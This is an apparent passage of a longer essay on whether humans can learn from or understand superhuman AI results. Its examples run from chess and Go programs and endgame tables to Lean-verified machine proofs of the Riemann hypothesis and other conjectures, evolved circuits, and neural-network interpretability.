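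Chess players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but combining them this way was new. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of the first four puzzles based on it and two of the next four. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only roughly, and they admit that it isn't obvious exactly what its puzzles have in common. Unlike physicists, who can state quantum mechanics precisely but lack a feel for it, the grandmasters may have acquired a feel for something that nobody could state precisely.

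The result is encouraging but weak. Four people took part, and each studied different concepts. The final puzzles may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, because the answers tended to be strange. Schut and colleagues think experienced players are less prone to this because they routinely look for surprising ideas. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have settled the question, but they don't describe one.

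### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides much more data. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game shocked spectators and changed the game's course.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used the superhuman program KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's choice. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017.

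The researchers also identified the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in the database. Before superhuman programs arrived, these novel moves were on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the difference shrank to about 0.09. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

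An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move in the chance of winning adds up, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) provides better evidence from 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Players who could not train with the new programs because of military service did not improve.

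The Korean data also suggest that players learn more from a program when they can test positions on it than when they can only study its moves. For 19 months after the match with Lee, professionals could study AlphaGo's published games but could not test positions on the program, and their play hardly changed. In October 2017 a strong program called Leela Zero became freely available. Players could give it any position, see its estimate of each side's chance of winning, and find out how it would answer a move they preferred. Their play then improved markedly.

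Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning, and not merely from its actions. That reasoning consisted of numbers and sample continuations, with no explanation in words. Players could also practise on their own mistakes and get immediate corrections, which would have helped even if they never worked out why a move was good. Some of the delay may have been the time it takes to learn a new style.

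### Reasons or memorised moves

If professionals had only memorised the programs' moves, they would have learned much less than their improvement suggests. Shin, Kim and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways.

About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed those, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Play also improved up to about move 50, although memorised moves should help mainly at the start of a game. By move 21, about 99% of games had followed a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the database. Players also replied better after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred move, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

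The researchers also checked whether players had copied the novel moves from machines. They added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the database and dated them just before superhuman programs arrived, so that any human move that copied one of these sequences would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests rule out copying whole sequences as the full explanation, but players might still have memorised smaller patterns. A Go position that is new as a whole can contain a familiar corner, so somebody who had memorised good corner patterns would play better even on boards nobody had ever seen.

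Players can explain at least some of what they learned. Go teachers used to warn against invading a corner early in the game, because the invader gained a little territory while the opponent built a strong wall facing the rest of the board. The programs often invaded early but left out two moves that had traditionally finished the sequence, which kept the wall weaker and let the invader play elsewhere first. Professionals now do the same and can explain why the old advice was wrong.

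In the Korean data, however, players improved mostly in the first 50 moves. They showed no visible gain between moves 51 and 140, when groups of stones fight each other and human players fall furthest behind machines. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that these positions may be too complex, and too different from one game to the next, for players to discover general principles. Players could be missing a concept or just be unable to calculate far enough, and it is unclear from the data which.

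### Passing a machine's idea from person to person

A machine's idea becomes part of human knowledge only once people can retain it without the machine. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,155 people and a simple game.

Players made ten moves through a network of points, gaining or losing points with each move. The obvious strategy was to take the largest gain available on each move, which could earn at most 2,000 points. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a region where every move earned 400. The best possible score was 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

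The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Later players could choose a player from the previous generation and study their moves. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had already discovered the better strategy. Players knew that some of those they could study might be machines, but not which ones.

In the groups without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 groups with machines, people in every later generation used it, long after the machines had gone. In the other six, people learned it and then lost it. In the groups with machines, about 30% to 50% of people in each generation described the strategy in writing, so many could state it as well as use it.

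This strategy was hard to find but easy to understand, since "accept small losses early" sums it up. Brinkmann and colleagues had chosen it for both qualities. In pilot experiments, people discovered simpler strategies without help, and could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. As with AlphaZero's concepts, the researchers had selected something people could probably learn.

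People have also used a machine's discovery to beat another machine. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, and it found that KataGo often failed to protect a large group of stones that formed a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied how the program exploited this weakness and in 2023 beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play. A program can be far stronger than any human overall and still have a weakness that a person can understand and exploit.

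### Perfect play that nobody can explain

Chess endgame tables are the best example of machine play that people have mostly been unable to explain. A table gives the result and the best move for every possible position with a few pieces. To build one, a program starts with every possible checkmate and finds all the positions from which a player can checkmate in one move. It then finds the positions in which every move by the opponent leads to one of those, and keeps working backwards. Any position it never reaches is a draw.

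Complete tables now cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, or about 424 trillion positions. The longest forced win takes 549 moves. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a 262-move win from an earlier table and compared it to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian. He thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner.

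People can sometimes learn from simpler tables. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook, playing a computer that used a table to defend. The position could be won in 31 moves, and he was allowed 50. The computer often moved the rook away from its king, which textbooks advised against, and Browne failed to win. After a few weeks of study he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move, 19 moves later than necessary. Chess writers have since put some of the table's methods into words.

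Nobody has done the same for the 549-move win. The win may depend on a concept humans don't have, or there may be nothing to understand beyond the moves themselves. A short program generates the whole table from the rules of chess, so it isn't random like the box of switches. But it could still resemble Rule 110, where simple rules produce behaviour that has no general shortcut. In that case, a superhuman player would also have to calculate or remember the moves, and would understand them no better than people do.

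### Why games may be an easy case

The third premise of the case for incomprehensible technology is that such technology will rest on concepts humans can never understand. Superhuman ability alone doesn't imply this, since AlphaZero and the Go programs relied partly on ideas that people could learn. The fourth premise is that no teaching or tool can help people understand those concepts. Go professionals learned ideas that their profession had overlooked for generations, but nobody knows whether they could also learn the rest.

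Learning from a machine is also unusually easy in chess and Go. The board and rules never change, so even a surprising move uses a familiar piece or stone, and a player can see exactly what it does. Everyone agrees what counts as winning. A program can evaluate a student's attempt within seconds, and thousands of professionals have strong reasons to keep studying. A superhuman technology might involve parts, materials or goals that people have no names for, and testing an idea about it might take years. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast Go with protein folding, where DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but had not given people new intuitions about how proteins fold by 2025.

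However, the players had a disadvantage that people trying to understand superhuman technology might not have. DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaZero to win, not to teach, and neither could answer questions in words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that newer models can explain their moves in English. A fluent explanation may still leave out what made a move good, so researchers would need to test whether people who read the explanations play better in positions they have never seen. If they do, earlier players may have failed partly because they lacked a good teacher.

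## Machine-made proofs and designs that people can check but not fully explain

Go players judge a machine's idea by whether it helps them win. Mathematicians have a stricter test, because a computer can check every step of a proof even if nobody understands the argument yet. Late in 2026, computers checked proofs for several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Engineers also have circuits and programs that pass their tests but that nobody can fully explain, though passing tests gives less certainty than a checked proof.

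### How a computer checks a proof

Many mathematicians now check proofs with a programming language called Lean, in which a proof is a kind of program. A proof of "if A, then B" is a program that takes any proof of A and turns it into a proof of B. If a second program turns proofs of B into proofs of C, feeding the output of the first into the second gives a proof of "if A, then C". A computer can check this without any information about what A, B and C mean. It only has to confirm that each program receives the kind of input it accepts.

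A large proof contains millions of logical connections, and a small program called the kernel checks them one at a time against a few basic axioms. The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

People still have to understand a proof's final statement. If a careless definition counted 4 as a prime number, Lean would accept valid proofs about the wrong numbers. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard gave a similar warning in remarks that appear in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and people can agree on it in advance. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe writing a formal statement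 of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They published it more than a year before anyone used Lean to prove the hypothesis.

Since 1976, mathematicians have argued about proofs that only a computer can check. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. If some maps needed five colours, there would be one with the fewest regions. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that each arrangement could be replaced with a simpler one. The resulting map has fewer regions, so four colours are enough for it, and its colouring leads to a four-colouring of the original,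 which contradicts the assumption that the original needed five.

A student can follow this strategy in an afternoon, but nobody could work through all the cases by hand, and they gave little idea of why four colors are enough. In 1997 another team cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier confirmed the whole argument with a proof checker.

Proof checkers can also help when a proof is short enough to read but few people know the subject well enough to judge it. For this reason, the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users in 2020 to check one of his theorems. They confirmed it after half a year, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Scholze said the work also taught him what made his proof succeed, so checking a proof can sometimes help people understand it.

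### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula overestimates this by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for the primes below any number never grows much faster than that number's square root, which is 1,000 for a million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. It says that the inputs for which the function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some easily found exceptions.

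Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began working on the Riemann Hypothesis with an internal version of the company's AI model Claude on 6 October 2026. They had a proof by 16 November, and four days later he released it as 17.4 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. They used several checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

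Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all of the proof's 175,187 files and confirmed that they relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers accepted the proof in about 3 and 28 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person reading the proof at ten seconds a line would need about 24 years of full-time work.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, told the Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew the proof was correct, but "we just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

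The length of the code made the proof look harder to understand than it was. Alpöge had written that an ordinary written version would take more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated this. Three days later he said he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The code did run to 17 million lines, but that was also weak evidence of how difficult the ideas were. In September 2026 Claude had used about 13 million lines of Lean to check Fermat's Last Theorem, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, even though number theorists had understood a proof of that theorem for about thirty years.

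Alpöge also acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. On 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact version showed that most of the original length was avoidable. At ten seconds a line, a person working 40 hours a week could read it in a little over five weeks, though reading every line would not be enough to understand the proof.

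### The ideas in the Riemann proof

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi quotes Alpöge explaining that he started from a method the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The method depends on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a zero that repeats ten times as ten. So if every solution to a problem is a zero of that polynomial that repeats ten times, the problem has at most ten solutions.

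Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and it isn't clear what differentiating a whole number would mean. Claude suggested imitating repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To study the primes up to *X*, it proposed using √*X* links, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

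Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began writing an explanation for mathematicians almost at once, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His version of 22 November is 265 pages long and still lacks some steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his outline of the central argument, which has 15 steps and connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One of the main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. These two properties conflict. Among whole numbers, for example, the only multiple of 1,000 strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 is zero.

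On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. She wrote it with help from ChatGPT and used only results in print before Alpöge's announcement. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains the main idea. Holtz takes a weighted sum over primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The gap between *j*<sup>4</sup> and the next fourth power is roughly 4*j*<sup>3</sup>, so she multiplies each sample by 4*j*<sup>3</sup> to make it count for about as much as the whole gap.

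Holtz then proves that if the average of these samples stays below a certain bound, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A single zero off the critical line would make the sum swing high enough to push the average above that bound.

The note doesn't prove that the average stays below the ceiling, which is the hardest part of the argument. Holtz relies on the Lean proof for that, with its long chain of theta lifts. Twelve days after the announcement, mathematicians therefore had a short explanation of why one inequality would be enough, but not of why it holds. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports Maynard's view that no human yet fully understands the proof.

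### Whether the ideas were new

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. A new type of mathematics would be better evidence for the pessimist, since it might include concepts that people struggle to form. Jonathan Keating, also of Oxford, thought at first glance that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from earlier work. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of it was new theory.

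The parts that people have explained so far suggest a new connection between Stepanov's method, theta lifts and elliptic curves. Specialists were familiar with each of these, though few people knew all three well. The idea of chaining √*X* theta lifts was new, but Alpöge could state it in a sentence, and his colleagues could see why it was surprising. The unexplained parts might still contain something stranger than a new connection.

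People had also come close to some of AI's earlier results. In August 2026, Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, used Claude to prove that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was just over five-twelfths. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) reached a bound of the same size as Claude's by combining ideas from two much older papers, and asks whether somebody could have done so 26 years before Claude. If so, people already had the necessary concepts but had not thought to combine them.

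Something similar happened with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros only beyond a certain distance from the line. OpenAI announced a proof in October, with a 199-page explanation written by one of its models. Keating told Hindustan Times that it used many things people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. Any lack of mental capacity could be a limit of the kind Halford measured, since combining many ideas means keeping track of them all at once. People could still recognise the ideas afterwards. By November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gave another proof. A human mathematician supplied the idea, an OpenAI model wrote the first draft, and the mathematician then improved it.

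Some mathematicians object that proofs like these add little to human understanding. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the purpose of mathematics is to answer "why?" and that the Riemann proof does not do this at all. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him and several other critics. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Tao compared the work to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren.

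Tao had explained his concern in more detail in March. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports his view that people who work slowly towards a proof develop expertise, find new questions and record instructive dead ends. An AI can prove the same theorem without leaving any of this for people to use, and reading the finished proof may not make up for all of the loss. This loss affects how people learn mathematics, but it does not imply that they cannot learn what is in the proof.

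### A sphere nobody can picture

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released six papers by an internal model, with a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. Topologists have two standards for calling shapes the same. The looser standard lets them stretch and bend one shape into the other without tearing or gluing it. The stricter standard also requires the transformation to be smooth, without creating corners or creases. An exotic sphere matches an ordinary sphere only under the looser standard. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody knew whether any existed in four. One of OpenAI's papers describes infinitely many, but the Lean proof shows only that at least one exists.

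MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) notes that even experts can't picture a four-dimensional sphere, exotic or ordinary. They rely instead on invariants, calculations that give the same result for any two equivalent objects. The number of letters is an invariant for anagrams, so a seven-letter word can't be an anagram of an eight-letter one. The 177-page main paper uses a more elaborate invariant, Khovanov homology, to show that its spheres are not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary one.

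Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford University found new ideas in the work, some of which build on his own. Paul Wedrich of the University of Hamburg said that he and his colleagues had only begun to study the details, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). The lack of a full human explanation is no evidence that the ideas are beyond people, since the papers had only just appeared and Manolescu could already recognise part of the approach.

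Lean checked a different proof from the one in the main paper. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, that proof counts objects called non-abelian monopoles, which come from the mathematics of physical fields. Someone who understood all 177 pages of the main paper would know why the conjecture is false but might still be unable to explain the proof that Lean checked. A theorem can have several proofs, and people need to understand only one to know why it is true.

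### A certified proof that nobody had read

The VP versus VNP problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 13 rows and 13 columns, each calculation has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A method many students learn at university finds the determinant quickly by simplifying the table first, but it depends on changes of sign that the permanent lacks. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

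On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's proof of the conjecture, in a 70-page paper with a Lean version. Computers had confirmed the proof, but Anthropic said in its notes that no human mathematician had checked it.

OpenAI published its own proof about six hours later. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two approaches differ. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented and said that decades of mathematical work seemed to have happened within days. Researchers had barely begun to study the proofs, but people might learn more from them than two separate arguments. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of that week's results rely on the same framework from the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions,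 so people who learn that framework can use it to understand more than one of the results.

The lengths of these proofs also roughly indicate how well people have digested them. Mathematicians call the ratio of a computer proof's length to the human version's the de Bruijn factor. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested that the factor would probably be very large in this field. Anthropic's Lean proof has about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. At 50 lines a page, that is about 1,460 pages, or about 21 times the length of the paper.

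The compact Riemann proof is almost the same length and would fill about 1,520 pages. But the two fullest versions in ordinary mathematical language, which people prepared with extensive help from AI, are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long, so the ratio is close to one. Authors who understand a proof well can leave out steps that readers can fill in. The Riemann reconstructions are probably so long because nobody yet knows which steps those are.

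AI-generated proofs aren't always long. Noga Alon of Princeton University told Scientific American that an AI proof of a well-known conjecture about networks was surprisingly short.

### Circuits that work for unknown reasons

Long before 2026, engineers had met machine-made designs they could not explain. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a process like natural selection to design a circuit that distinguished a low tone from a high one. A computer generated random layouts, tried each on a real chip that software could rewire, kept the best and randomly changed them to make the next generation. After several thousand generations, it had a circuit that worked almost perfectly.

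Thompson gave the circuit no clock, the steady pulse an engineer would normally provide to time the tones against. The low tone repeated 1,000 times a second and the high one 10,000 times, while signals cross each part of such a chip in billionths of a second. It was unclear how such fast parts could measure such slow tones without a clock.

Thompson tested the circuit's parts by fixing them one at a time to a constant value. Most made no difference. A few mattered even though no wires led from them to the output, so they must have influenced other parts another way, perhaps through the power supply or electrical interference. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out much of what the circuit did, but they could trace its timing only to some subtle physical property of the chip.

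Engineers design chips so that parts affect each other only through the intended connections, which lets them study one part at a time. The selection process did not impose this restriction and kept whatever worked. The circuit was therefore hard to understand, even though it had at most a hundred parts and none of them behaved in a way that would puzzle physicists.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has produced similar results with wireless chips. At very high radio frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip determines how signals travel through it. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes and adjust them. Sengupta and his colleagues instead divided the area into small squares and used software to choose which squares should contain metal. Even a 16-by-16 grid allows about 10<sup>77</sup> patterns. A neural network quickly predicted how a pattern would behave, and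 a search program used the predictions to find a good one.

The group described this work in late 2024. The shapes looked random, and Sengupta said people could not really understand them, although some performed better than conventional designs. He also warned that human engineers still had to correct some of the software's mistakes. His group knows the equations that govern radio waves, can simulate how a signal moves through the metal, and can measure whether the finished chip works as intended. But they can't say what a particular square is for, because its effect depends on many of the others. In this reference's terms, they have an accurate theory of the chip but little intuitive understanding of its shape.

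Testing a device gives less assurance than checking a proof, because a test covers only the conditions in which somebody ran it, whereas the four-colour theorem covers every possible flat map. Thompson's circuit worked less well outside a narrow range of temperatures or on a different part of the chip. An engineer could have predicted this by understanding the circuit's timing, but not from laboratory tests alone. Engineers who don't understand a superhuman design would have the same problem, and would need to test it in far more conditions before trusting it.

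### Programs too long to read

AI has also begun to write software faster than people can read it. Claude wrote 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to NDTV, or about 49,000 lines an hour. A careful reviewer might read 300 an hour. If AI agents rewrote an old program in a new language and produced a million lines, one person reading at that rate would need about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, to read it all.

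Each line is still in a language that people designed, and a programmer can work out what any function does. Engineers can also check a rewritten program by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Even if nobody has read the whole program, engineers can understand the part that matters when something goes wrong, just as the manufacturer in Hayek's economy can find out why tin is expensive.

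People may still become worse at this if they stop writing programs themselves. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said staff were moving from doing work to verifying it. A reviewer who has never built a similar program may find it harder to notice what is missing. This resembles Tao's concern about mathematics, since programmers also learn by making and correcting mistakes.

### Looking inside neural networks

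Engineers do not fully understand the neural networks they build. They write the program that trains a network, but the training sets billions of numbers inside it, and nobody decides what each one is for. If a single neuron, one of the simple units that make up a network, responds to several unrelated things, it is hard to understand the network by studying neurons individually.

Knowing what each neuron does would not be enough to explain the whole network, because a single answer might depend on thousands of neurons working together. Researchers who understood nine in ten of the neurons in a network of 500,000 would also still have 50,000 left to explain. A less ambitious approach is to translate some of the network's internal activity into text.

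Such a translation could help a person follow one decision without understanding the whole network. But the text might leave out something important, as a chess program's account of its own moves might. Researchers can test the translation by changing the activity inside the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as they would expect from the text. If it does, the text describes something real about the network but may still be incomplete.

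### Missing explanations, too many parts or ideas beyond us

People may lack an explanation for a machine-made proof or design because nobody has written one yet, because it has too many parts for anyone to follow, or because the explanation depends on an idea that humans cannot form. These causes are hard to tell apart at first, but further work on the problem can help distinguish them.

If nobody has written the explanation yet, steady work should fill the gaps. This has been happening with the Riemann hypothesis, although the hardest part still has no short explanation. The exotic spheres and the proofs about the permanent are too recent for anyone to judge how quickly people will understand them.

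The proof of the four-colour theorem and a million-line program both have too many parts for anyone to keep in mind at once, though people can understand more of the cases or functions with more work. Teams can push this limit back by dividing the work, as mathematicians did to classify the finite simple groups. Neural networks also have too many parts, but they are harder to divide up because their parts work together so closely.

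Thompson's circuit and Sengupta's chips are harder to classify. They might have a simple explanation that relates more parts at once than human working memory can hold, or they might be irreducible in Wolfram's sense, in which case a superhuman engineer would not understand them any better. Nobody has shown which is true.

To test whether an idea is beyond human understanding, researchers would need a machine that could explain its reasoning well and experts with plenty of time to study it. If the experts kept failing at the same step, even after the machine had broken it down and tried different approaches, that would be much better evidence of a hard limit than an unread proof. It would not prove one, because a better teacher might succeed. None of these cases comes close to meeting that standard, so none is evidence of a hard limit.

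These proofs are also a limited test of the pessimist's claim, because the models learned from human mathematics and people chose the problems. The solutions were therefore likely to use ideas related to human ones. A superhuman mind that chose its own problems might prove theorems that people could not state or understand, even though Lean could still check the proofs.
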